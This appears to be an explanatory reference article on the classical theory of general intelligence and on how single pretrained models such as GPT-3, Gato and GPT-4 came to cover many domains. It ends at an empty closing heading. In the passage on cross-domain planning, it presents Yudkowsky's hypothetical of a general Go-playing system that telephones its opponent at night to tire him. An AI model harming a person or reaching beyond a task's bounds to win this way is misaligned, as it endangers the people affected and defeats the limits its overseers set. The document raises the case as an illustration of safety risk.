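# Single Pretrained AI Models Across Many Domains and the Classical Idea of General Intelligence

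## What did the classical theorists mean by general intelligence?

In artificial intelligence (AI), general intelligence is the ability of a single system to learn and act well in many different fields, as people do. The AI programs of the twentieth century each did only one job. From the 1960s onward, a few writers asked what would follow if someone built a machine with general intelligence, and whether it would go on to surpass people. The best known are the British statistician I. J. Good, the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Here, "classical theorists" refers to these writers, who developed their ideas before large language models existed.

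Since about 2020, those ideas have had a practical test. Companies now train one neural network on a large, mixed body of data, mostly text, and then adapt it to particular uses. These pretrained models translate, write code and poetry, and answer medical questions, which some observers think partly vindicates the classical theorists. The models also do badly at some tasks that people find no harder. Whether this unevenness undermines that view depends a good deal on what the theorists claimed.

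### Narrow systems and general ones

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. Both are narrow AI, meaning a system built for one task or a small family of tasks. A narrow system can be strong and pursue goals, but it can handle few kinds of task. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), two of Yudkowsky's colleagues, described the leading chess programs as both narrow AI and "goal-directed".

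Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, considered this lack of range the main shortcoming of the AI of their day. They pointed out that Deep Blue became world chess champion but could not play checkers, let alone drive a car or make a scientific discovery. They compared such programs with animals. A beaver builds dams but cannot learn to build a hive as a bee does, while a human who watches both animals can learn to do both jobs. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, which proposed a definition of intelligence for any machine, drew the contrast within chess. If the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

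Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described the opposite of a narrow system, which he called an ultraintelligent machine. He meant a machine that would be far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The definition is broader than this argument requires. A machine that excelled at designing machines but was bad at poetry would not meet the definition, yet it could still start the chain of redesign, unless good design also requires most other intellectual skills.

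Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, set a similar standard. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outdoes the most capable people in "practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. The word "practically" leaves only a little room for weak spots. Bostrom denied that a company or the scientific community counts as a superintelligence, even though each can do things that no individual can, partly because they do much worse than one human brain in many fields. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a looser wording, quoted in a critical discussion by Yorick Wilks (2019), which describes intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds "across many very general cognitive domains". Wilks explained that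 Bostrom needed to specify many domains because computers have long beaten people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess.

Good and Bostrom defined machines more intelligent than people. Neither definition covers what makes a mind general, whatever its level of intelligence, but Yudkowsky addresses that question.

### Why one mind can learn so many fields

Yudkowsky started by comparing people with chimpanzees. By his figures, the two share 95% of their DNA and a human brain is only three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet people learn a far greater variety of fields. People did not evolve instincts for building skyscrapers or for special relativity. He concluded that human brains must have something chimpanzee brains lack, which lets people learn subjects they have no inborn preparation for, and he called it general intelligence. An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would likewise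 be able to learn a great variety of domains, including some it had no information about when its makers switched it on.

He kept this definition free of any theory about the mechanism and separate from the general factor that psychologists find in test scores, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in people's results on many tests. That factor describes differences among humans. In Yudkowsky's analogy, someone who wants to build the first flying machine should ask how birds stay up at all, and has little use for knowing why one pigeon flies faster than another.

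The species comparison is good evidence that a wide ability exists, but weaker evidence about what that ability consists of, because there is only one species to study. Yudkowsky inferred that if one kind of brain does better than its relatives at shipbuilding, smithing and spear-fighting, those activities must have some mental work in common. Shipbuilding and smithing, for example, both involve correcting one's movements in real time. Someone who has heard of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, can see this likeness, but an ancient Greek would have missed it. Yudkowsky offered this as a simplified illustration and warned that the truth would be much more complicated. In a 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he made the argument more briefly, saying that humans design cars even though they have a visual cortex but no car-design cortex.

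Yudkowsky used cars again in his reply to an imaginary proposal to make AI safe by building one that knows how to do good things but not bad things. He compared this with asking for a machine that can drive blue cars but not red ones. To drive any blue car reliably, the machine has to cope with roads whose exact surface and layout nobody can list in advance, and red cars use the same roads. A machine that can drive blue cars is therefore a tiny step from driving red ones. An engineer who wanted to prevent that would have to add a special restriction, and if it broke, the machine would be able to drive red cars.

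The car example is deliberately easy, and Yudkowsky gave an equally silly one at the opposite extreme, the belief that nobody could write a program to play tic-tac-toe without giving it every ability of a human mind. Some tasks do have specialised solutions, and he conceded that superhuman Go had turned out not to need general AI, contrary to some serious predictions. The disputes that matter lie between these extremes. For example, he considered it plausible that an AI could at some point be superhuman at engineering and still not very good at modelling human psychology. How closely two abilities are related is a factual question in each case, and the car analogy does not answer it for engineering and psychology.

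Yudkowsky argued that people err in a predictable direction. They see the surface differences between fields but miss the shared mental work for which they have no theory. Learning about the brain has already revealed some of that work. He argued that learning more should reveal more, so a careful person ought to believe now that fields have more in common than they appear to. But AI has also shown that some abilities are more separate than people thought. Chess was once considered the height of intellect, yet Legg and Hutter observed that a program can play it mostly by brute-force search. Go also turned out to be separable from the rest of thinking. Taken together, the evidence gives reason to expect some hidden connections and some hidden separations.

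Yudkowsky also expected a general system to plan across fields, and used AlphaGo as his example. AlphaGo searches for a winning position only through legal moves on the board. It could not telephone its opponent, Lee Sedol, in the middle of the night, even though tiring him would make a win the next day more likely. A general system with the same goal might find that plan, but it would have to learn that there is a human on the other side of the board, that humans need sleep, that a ringing telephone wakes them, how telephones work, and that some internet services connect to the telephone network. Each piece of knowledge is useless without the others, since knowing about telephones does not help a system that does not know what a human is.

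This is a stricter test than a long list of skills. A system could pass separate examinations on Go, sleep and telephones and never combine that knowledge in one plan. Bostrom and Yudkowsky made a related point when they noted that people left footprints on the Moon although none of their ancestors had faced anything like a vacuum. They argued that this kind of generality makes safety harder to ensure, because an engineer can list what might go wrong inside a nuclear reactor and design against each item, but nobody can write such a list for a system that acts in situations no human has yet met.

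### A formula for generality

Legg and Hutter tried to express generality in mathematics. They collected informal definitions of human intelligence from experts and boiled them down to a sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts upon. The two take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation together with a reward, which is a number, and the agent responds with an action. The agent learns what its goal is only through the rewards, much as a dog learns a trick through treats, so the same agent can face a chess game in one environment and a coin-guessing game in another. The formula then reads:

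$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is one environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
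- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it always lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop will print it. A long random string has high complexity.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. It halves with every extra bit of complexity.
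- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum over all the environments, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, nearly everybody expects the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 to continue with 10. A polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but an intelligent person does not choose it. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure on which preferring the simpler hypothesis raises the score on average.

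The weights add up to at most 1, so $\Upsilon$ is in effect a weighted average of the agent's scores. (Dividing by the total weight would make it an exact weighted average without changing any ranking.) As an example with invented numbers, suppose that only three environments existed, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits.

| Agent | Score at 2 bits (weight 0.25) | Score at 3 bits (weight 0.125) | Score at 10 bits (weight about 0.001) | Weighted sum |
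|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | about 0.001 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.225 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 |

Agent A is perfect at the most complex task but comes last by a wide margin. Legg and Hutter similarly ranked Deep Blue below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations and picks an action at random a tenth of the time. Agents B and C tie, although B is steady across the two simple environments and C does very well in one and fails completely in the other. The formula sets no minimum score for any single environment, so an agent that fails completely in one loses at most that environment's weight, which is close to zero for a complex environment.

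The tolerance has limits, because failures in simple environments lower $\Upsilon$ the most. Legg and Hutter noted that an agent with a very high $\Upsilon$ must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. But an environment is simple in this sense if a short program can simulate it, which is a poor guide to what people find easy. A kitchen is familiar, yet a program that simulated one in detail would be enormous. Complex environments aren't always difficult, either. Legg and Hutter gave the example of a very complex environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

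They wondered whether a person's universal intelligence might be "not that high" compared with that of some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain serves the human senses. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment in $E$, weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with the agent's experience so far, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no procedure can compute $K$ exactly. For the same reason, nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ for a real system, so a practical test has to approximate it. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to do this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

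The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomed the link between intelligence and good decisions in a wide range of environments but rejected Occam's razor as the motivation for the formula. The choice of weights matters for systems with uneven abilities, because changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two systems with different strengths. Legg and Hutter themselves described the weighting of different areas as a fundamental problem, one they had already encountered in human intelligence tests.

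### Five claims inside one idea

The texts above contain at least five claims, some of which could be true while others are false. The division and labels are this reference's own, not the classical theorists'.

| Label | Content |
|---|---|
| Breadth claim | One system can perform well in many unrelated domains. |
| Shared-core claim | Different domains rest on the same underlying mental work, so that skill in one lies near skill in others. |
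| New-domain claim | A general system can learn domains that nobody prepared it for, and plan across several at once. |
| Evenness claim | A general system sits at roughly one level, so that one can place it as a whole below, within or above the human range. |
| Route claim | Generality will come from a few insights into design rather than from vast data and computing power. |

The classical theorists all firmly held the breadth claim. Good and Bostrom included breadth in their definitions, then argued about when such machines would arrive or what they would do. Legg and Hutter could cite proofs that AIXI approaches the best possible performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. But nobody can build AIXI, so these proofs don't establish what real machines can do.

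The shared-core claim is mainly Yudkowsky's, and the economist Robin Hanson argued against it. But Yudkowsky treated the nearness of abilities as a matter of degree. In the conversation with Ngo, he did not rule out that a shallow system with a vast memory and a deep search might prove a very hard theorem without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. Bostrom reached a similar view from neuroscience. He argued in 1998 that the human neocortex starts out as a fairly flexible, general-purpose mechanism and that its specialised areas form later through experience. He cited an experiment in which researchers rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets, which then became sensitive to visual features, and another in which people blind from an early age used their visual cortex to read Braille. These results are evidence for a common way of learning, but they do not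 show that someone who has learned one field is close to mastering the next. Bostrom acknowledged that it would count against his view if each mental function were found to depend on its own complicated inborn wiring.

Legg and Hutter did not need the shared-core claim. Their formula places no limits on how the agent works internally, so a large bundle of separate specialists could in principle earn a high score. The new-domain claim is closer to their purpose, because an agent starts without knowing which environment it is in and has to find out by acting. Bostrom and Yudkowsky made the new-domain claim just as firmly when they described AGI as operating across situations that nobody can predict.

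The theorists were much more tentative about the route claim, and they disagreed about it. Good believed that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, wrote that it suspected AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight", not a hardware problem. In his account of general intelligence, Yudkowsky attributed the human advantage to new algorithms, improvements to old ones, bigger brains and other resources, and said that nobody knew how many such things there were.

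Bostrom fits the route claim worst, because his forecast relies on data and computing power as well as insight. He blamed the failures of early AI on hardware that was too slow, and he estimated that human-level AI would need between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. He saw little promise in CYC, a project whose staff had typed in facts and rules by hand for over a decade. He looked instead to a machine that would learn as a child does, from rich sensory input, using perhaps only two or three learning rules borrowed from the brain.

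### One level, or many?

The evenness claim comes mostly from a picture in Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences. He described the scale of intelligence that people usually imagine, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He then drew a longer line, with the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near its left end. Elsewhere, in a passage quoted in Wikipedia's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he called the idiot and Einstein "nearly indistinguishable points on the scale of minds-in-general". He used the picture to argue that a steadily improving AI would seem to leap from stupidity to genius, because the human stretch of the line is so short.

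The leap looks like that only if the AI occupies one point on the line at a time. If it is ahead of Einstein in one field and behind the village idiot in another, it crosses the human range on different dates in different fields, and there may be no single moment of overtaking. Yudkowsky's line depends on the one-point assumption, but he did not argue for it in that passage. Bostrom made much the same assumption in 1998, when he wrote of a feedback loop that would begin once AI "reaches human level", as though there were one threshold to cross. Stuart Armstrong, in a paper on predictions about AI, tied generality to human-level performance by using "AGI" for a machine with human-comparable cognitive performance.

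Yudkowsky warned against confusing the general part of human intelligence with the part specific to humans. People make this mistake, he argued, because they know of only one species with general intelligence. A mind could be far more general than a chimpanzee's and still weaker than a person's, for instance because it lacked the specialized abilities that evolution gave humans for running, throwing stones and outwitting one another. It would be a kind of mind that nobody has seen before, and it would not resemble a disabled human.

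He also held that a general mind need not be good at everything. Humans learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively much easier. He thought humans were terrible programmers partly because they have to adapt brain areas that evolved for seeing and hearing, and that an AI able to rewrite its own code might find programming easy. Some problems would be too hard for any general mind, such as recovering a long random string from a securely scrambled version of it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky called it debatable whether human intelligence is truly general, given that people are better at some mental tasks than at others. Good had noticed that the computers of the 1960s were faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation, but that people were ahead in imagination.

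The picture of the line and the warnings about generality are compatible, up to a point. Legg and Hutter's formula also puts every mind on one line, and it gives agents B and C the same place despite their different profiles. Minds can therefore be ranked overall even if none of them is equally good at everything. But nobody can tell from the formula which jobs agent C will fail at, and "human level" on such a scale would not mean human level at any particular job. Yudkowsky counted a mind as general if it could learn a significantly wider range of things than a chimpanzee can, but he did not specify how large the gaps in its abilities could grow before the word "general" stopped fitting.

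## How did one pretrained model come to cover so many domains?

The breadth claim is the easiest of the five to test because it needs only one system that performs well in many unrelated domains. But people use "one system" to mean either a shared design or a single trained network. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, pointed out that engineers often reuse the same design for many tasks while training a new network for each, which produces a set of specialists. A generalist is a single network that uses the same weights (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) for every task. The breadth claim is about generalists, and the few that existed before 2018 covered only a handful of tasks.

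### One task, one dataset, one network

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) shows how researchers built language tools at the time. Google's engineers trained each network on pairs of sentences, one in a particular language and the other its translation into a second. For a public English–French test they used 36 million pairs, and for English–German 5 million. The basic English–French network took about six days to train on 96 graphics processors. The English–French networks could only translate English into French, but they did it well. On a scale from 0 to 6, human raters gave a group of eight of them about 4.5 on average, compared with 3.9 for the best system of the older kind and 4.8 for human translators.

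Question answering had its own data. Many researchers used the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has about 88,000 training questions, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph that contains the answer. Every answer is a run of words from the paragraph, so many designers built systems that could only copy words from it.

Coding tools were even more limited. For *DeepCoder*, Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016) invented a small programming language with 34 functions. Users gave the system examples of a program's inputs and outputs. In one case the input was a list of positive and negative numbers, and the output was −12, −20, −32, −36, −68. A neural network used patterns in the examples, such as the outputs all being negative, divisible by four and in descending order, to estimate which functions the program probably contained. A separate search procedure then tried combinations of the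 likely functions until one matched the examples. In this case, the matching program kept the negative numbers, multiplied them by four, sorted them and reversed the order. DeepCoder could solve problems about as hard as the simplest ones on programming contest websites, but users couldn't describe the program they wanted in English.

*The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) trained one network on ten language tasks, each with its own dataset, by rewriting every example as a question, such as "What is the translation from English to German?" It compared this joint network with ten networks of the same design, each trained on one task. The joint network was much better at extracting facts from text when the training questions had not covered those facts. But its translations scored 16.1 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches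 a human one, while the translation specialist scored 25.5. Changing the order of training made the joint network's translations even worse but improved it overall, bringing the sum of its ten scores to about 572, compared with about 586 for the ten specialists.

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) thought that this approach would not go much further. They described the systems of the day as "narrow experts". The two most ambitious attempts at joint training had used 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and goal. For a system meant to pick up tasks in general, each combination counts as only one example, and machine learning usually needs hundreds or thousands. Anyone was unlikely to assemble thousands of datasets by hand, but Radford and colleagues suggested that this was unnecessary because people already demonstrate many tasks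 in what they write.

### Why next-word prediction teaches many skills

A language model estimates what comes next in a text. It works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives a probability to every token that might follow. The probability of a whole passage is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the passage, $n$ is its length, and $s_i$ is its $i$-th token. During training, the model takes the tokens so far and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The penalty is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigned to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 1 bit, and a probability of one eighth gives 3 bits. The training program changes the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, then moves on to more text. No one has to label the text,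 because it already contains the correct next token.

The penalty works the same way whatever the text is about, so any knowledge that makes the next word easier to guess will reduce it. A model needs some geography to finish the sentence "The capital of Peru is", and to finish a line of a computer program it needs to know the programming language and what the earlier lines did. Knowing how to translate can help too, because some pages give the same words in two languages. Radford and colleagues found examples in the web pages they collected, including a man who disliked the word "perfume" and preferred the French "parfum", and a news item that quoted a politician in French and then gave the English.

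They also had a more formal argument. Suppose a translation exercise appears as one string of text: an instruction to translate into French, an English sentence, and its French version. Ordinary translation training penalises the model for mistakes in the French part, while next-word training penalises it for mistakes anywhere in the string, including the French part. A model that predicted the whole string as well as possible would therefore also translate as well as possible. This argument concerns an ideal model, and in early experiments Radford and colleagues found that models learned tasks much more slowly this way than when trained on them directly.

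The writer Gwern Branwen described the likely order of learning in his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The figures below are his rough estimates of the average penalty per character of English.

| Penalty (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing yet: every character is equally likely |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how to spell and punctuate them |
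| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| About 2 | Enough about word order for sentences to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Pronouns and styles of writing, so that a few sentences at a time sound human |
| About 0.7 | As much as a person who plays the same guessing game |

A model makes the easy gains first, and by the end its remaining mistakes are mostly ones that people would notice at once but that add very little to its average error. For example, a model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random will often get Janelle's pronoun wrong, yet Branwen estimated that this adds less than 0.02 bits per character. To remove the last errors, a model has to keep track of who is alive, or know that ice cream in a freezer does not melt.

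Branwen thought that networks start by memorising because it is easy. A network can store tens of thousands of sums as separate facts, but it cannot store every sum on the internet, so with enough data a general method for adding becomes a more efficient way to predict them. He admitted that he had not originally found this argument convincing. It establishes that perfect prediction would take great skill, but leaves open whether any real network would acquire that skill. Doing so might have needed more text than exists or a completely different design, and only an experiment could settle the question.

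### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In 2019, Radford and colleagues described OpenAI's GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They trained it on text from about 8 million web pages, which they found by following links that Reddit users had posted and others had upvoted. They then tested it on tasks it had not been specifically trained for.

The results were broad but mostly weak. GPT-2 scored 55 on a test of answering questions about a passage, where people score 89. When Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:", which internet users write before a short summary, to the end of a news article, the model produced something like a summary. But by the usual measure, its summaries were barely better than three random sentences from the article. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. It scored 11.5 on BLEU when translating French into English, while the best system trained without paired translations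 scored 33.5. Even that surprised the researchers, because they had tried to remove foreign-language pages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained in the training data. They considered the model far from usable in practice.

A year later OpenAI built a much larger model with almost the same design. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave GPT-3 175 billion weights and trained it on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the training mixture was filtered web text from an archive called Common Crawl, and the rest was pages of the kind GPT-2 had used, books and Wikipedia. They then set it tasks by putting examples in the prompt, which is the text a user gives the model to continue. A prompt for translation could look like this:

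```
cheese → fromage
bread → pain
milk →
```

The model only continues the text. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with "milk", a likely next word is "lait". If the list instead pairs foods with categories such as "dairy" and "bakery", the likely next word is "dairy". The same network, with the same weights, completes both lists. The examples show the model what to do, as 36 million sentence pairs did for Google's translator, but they don't change the weights or affect the next prompt. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning. They usually gave the model between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit, and also tried giving it one example or only an instruction. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it met in training.

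One test of what the examples contribute asks for the last word of a passage. GPT-2 often gave words that could continue the sentence but not end it, because nothing in its input indicated that the sentence stopped there. GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no examples and 86.4% with several fill-in-the-blank examples, compared with a previous record of 68%. A single example lowered its score slightly, perhaps because one is too few to make the pattern clear. The benefit also depended on model size, as the smallest model in the series scored almost 20 percentage points lower with fill-in-the-blank examples than without them.

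The table compares GPT-3, with examples in its prompt, with the best specialised results that Brown and colleagues found.

| Test | GPT-3 | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA, % correct) | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions, % correct) | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| English to Romanian (BLEU) | 21.0 | 38.5 |
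| High-school reading exam (RACE, % correct) | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| Does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? (WiC, % correct) | 49.4 | 76.1 |

GPT-3 was ahead on two of these tests and well behind on the other five. On the last one, it did no better than random guessing with any wording the researchers tried. It translated into English much better than out of it, as expected for a model whose training text was 93% English. Brown and colleagues also doubted that 35.0 was the best French-to-English score anyone had achieved. Some test questions had probably been in the training data, because a bug had stopped part of their filter from working. They estimated that this made little difference on most tests and marked the results where it might have.

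The comparison with GPT-2 is better evidence of breadth than the comparison with specialist systems. In one year, the French-to-English translation score rose from 11.5 to 39.2 and the share of factual questions answered correctly rose about sevenfold, although nobody had worked specifically on either task.

### From text predictor to assistant

GPT-3 was awkward to use because it continued text, so it might follow a question with another question, as on an exam paper. Developers address this in two steps. They first train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, which is called instruction tuning. They then ask people to compare pairs of responses, train a second network to predict which one people will prefer, and use its scores to adjust the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This second step is called reinforcement learning from human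 feedback. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The smaller model cannot have contained more knowledge than GPT-3, but it was better at using its knowledge to do what people asked.

Reinforcement learning can also improve the skills themselves where a computer can check the result. A model attempts a mathematics problem or a program many times, the computer checks the answer or runs the program, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. Since the model is no longer copying human examples, it can in principle surpass them. Developers relied heavily on this training to make the "reasoning models" that appeared from 2024 onwards, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

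The gain from reinforcement learning depends on whether the reward measures the right thing. Google's engineers had already tried it on their translator in 2016, rewarding overlap with human translations. The training raised the BLEU score by nearly a point, but people who compared 500 translations rated the new version no better than the old one (4.44 versus 4.46). Tests show whether a program works more reliably than word overlap shows whether a translation is good, but many kinds of work have no such tests.

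### Adding games and robots

GPT-3 handled only text. Gato, which Reed and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2022, extended the method to actions. The researchers turned every kind of data into numbered tokens, including small squares of images, button presses in video games, and the forces at a robot's joints, which they rounded to one of 1,024 levels. Gato learned to predict the next token much as a language model does, but only its errors on text and actions counted in training. To play a game, it takes in the screen as tokens, produces a button press, and repeats with the next screen. The researchers normally started it off with a recorded demonstration of the task done well, much like the examples in a GPT-3 prompt.

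Gato, a model with 1.2 billion weights, learned 604 tasks in about four days of training. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert's performance, it scored over 50 on more than 450 of them. It also captioned pictures, and it stacked blocks with a real robot arm about as well as a system built for that task. It could hold a conversation, though its replies were often shallow or wrong.

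Text and pictures made up less than 15% of Gato's training mixture. Its control data came mostly from recordings of specialist programs that had each learned a task through reinforcement learning, and Gato learned to imitate them. So Gato is good evidence that one small network can hold hundreds of different skills, but weak evidence that a generalist can acquire them without specialists to copy.

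Gato also offers an unusually fair comparison between a generalist and a specialist, because Reed and colleagues trained a second network of the same size and design on Atari games alone. The specialist beat the average human score in 44 games, while Gato matched or beat it in 23. At a fixed size, then, training on many domains made the network considerably worse at Atari. Reed and colleagues expected a larger network to reduce the gap, and their tests on three sizes suggested it would. They had kept Gato small so it could react quickly enough to control a robot.

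Gato's developers also tested whether its training helped a smaller version learn four held-back tasks from a limited number of demonstrations. Training on everything gave the best results on a balancing task and a simulated assembly task. On a navigation task, it was no better than training on similar tasks alone. On the Atari game Boxing, a network with no pretraining did better than any of the pretrained ones. In its training with a robot arm, Gato had only seen red blocks stacked on blue ones. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained only on those demonstrations succeeded 0.5% of the time.

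Later researchers often started from a language model that could already interpret images. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024), for example, adapted such a model to robot control, video games and computer interfaces. The resulting agent picked up objects in unfamiliar simulated rooms in 83% of attempts. It outperformed a specialist trained with the simulator's exact data, which a real robot would not have.

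The frontier models of 2026 owe more to GPT-3 than to Gato. A single model can translate between dozens of languages, explain a contract, discuss a medical case, read a chart or a photograph, and write a poem. It can also write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Some of this relies on tools outside the network, such as a search engine or a calculator, and a single chat product may pass some jobs to other models. But the same set of weights handles the languages, medicine, law and programming. By that standard the breadth claim is true, at least for work that people can do through text and images on a computer, though there is much less evidence for physical work.

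### Did the generalist displace the specialist?

A general model can outperform a specialised one on some tasks in the specialised model's own field. Many people had expected companies to take a general model and train a better one for each profession, and finance was an early test of this. In 2023 the data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights, on a mixture that was about half financial documents. Later that year, researchers compared its published results with those of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not designed for finance. GPT-4 was clearly better at judging the tone of financial news and at answering questions that required arithmetic on company reports. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people and organisations.

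The same happened in medicine. Google had adapted one of its general models to medical questions and called it Med-PaLM 2. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 with no special medical training and changed only the prompt. Their method, which doesn't need a doctor at any step, finds solved questions similar to the new one, has the model write out its reasoning, asks the question several times with the answer options reordered, and picks the most common answer. GPT-4 got the best results to date on all nine sets of medical questions. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, it got just under 10 in every hundred wrong, compared with about 13 or 14 for the best specialist model, a 27% reduction in errors. The method still relied on medical questions that someone had already answered, and doing well in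 an exam is not the same as treating patients.

GPT-4 was newer than most of its rivals and had almost certainly taken far more computing power to train, so its advantage doesn't prove that general training beats specialised training when everything else is equal. In the Atari experiment, which held size constant, the specialised model did better. The most likely explanation for GPT-4's advantage is that a company can spread the cost of a general model over millions of customers in every field, so it can afford to make that model much bigger than anyone would make a model for finance alone. A better general model is often available by the time a specialised one is ready.

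The same thing happened within one company in programming contests. OpenAI entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, with o1-ioi, a version of its o1 reasoning model prepared for the event. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), o1-ioi divided each problem into its official subtasks, generated 10,000 programs for each subtask, and chose among them using a complicated procedure designed by people. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, which received each problem whole, generated 1,000 programs, and used a much simpler selection method. o3 still did better than o1-ioi and passed the gold-medal mark within 50 submissions. It also seemed to have learned part of the hand-designed strategy by itself. But o3 attempted the problems after the contest and had more reinforcement learning, so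 the gain did not come from dropping the special procedure.

Such procedures can still help a weaker model. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) reports a gold-level result on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model whose weights anyone can download. The researchers used a method made for contests, in which they had the model write many programs, grouped the ones that behaved alike, ranked the groups, and submitted programs from each in turn.

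The change was even quicker at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024 Google DeepMind used two specialist systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. People first translated the problems into a formal language that a computer can check. The systems solved four of the six problems but took up to three days on some of them, whereas students have two sessions of four and a half hours. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. In 2025 DeepMind instead used a version of its general model Gemini, which read the problems in ordinary English, wrote its proofs in English within the time limit, and scored 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI asked former medallists to grade the proofs of an experimental general-purpose model and announced the same score.

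These general models had some special preparation. DeepMind said that it had trained Gemini further on mathematical reasoning and given it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems. Still, Gemini could also do many other things, whereas AlphaGeometry 2 could do only geometry.

Specialized programs still outperform general models in some fields. In chess, an engine such as Stockfish examines millions of positions a second, while a language model has to produce its moves as text. OpenAI's o3 won a tournament for general-purpose models in August 2025, but Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, judged its play to be about as good as a casual club player's. Stockfish is far stronger than Carlsen. In biology, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional positions of a protein's atoms from the sequence of its building blocks, using what it learned from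 structures measured in the laboratory. A general model can explain how proteins fold, but a biologist who needs the coordinates will still use AlphaFold or a similar program.

Chess and protein structure prediction both have inputs and outputs in a fixed form unlike ordinary prose. Chess has a perfect simulator to learn from, and protein structure prediction has a large collection of precise measurements. Under those conditions, a small purpose-built system can do a great deal with little computing power, so there is little reason to replace it. A general model can also run Stockfish or AlphaFold as a tool, as a person can. The general model then needs the skill to decide when to use the tool and what to do with the result, but the specialist system still produces the chess moves or protein structures.

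## Whose forecast did these models bear out?

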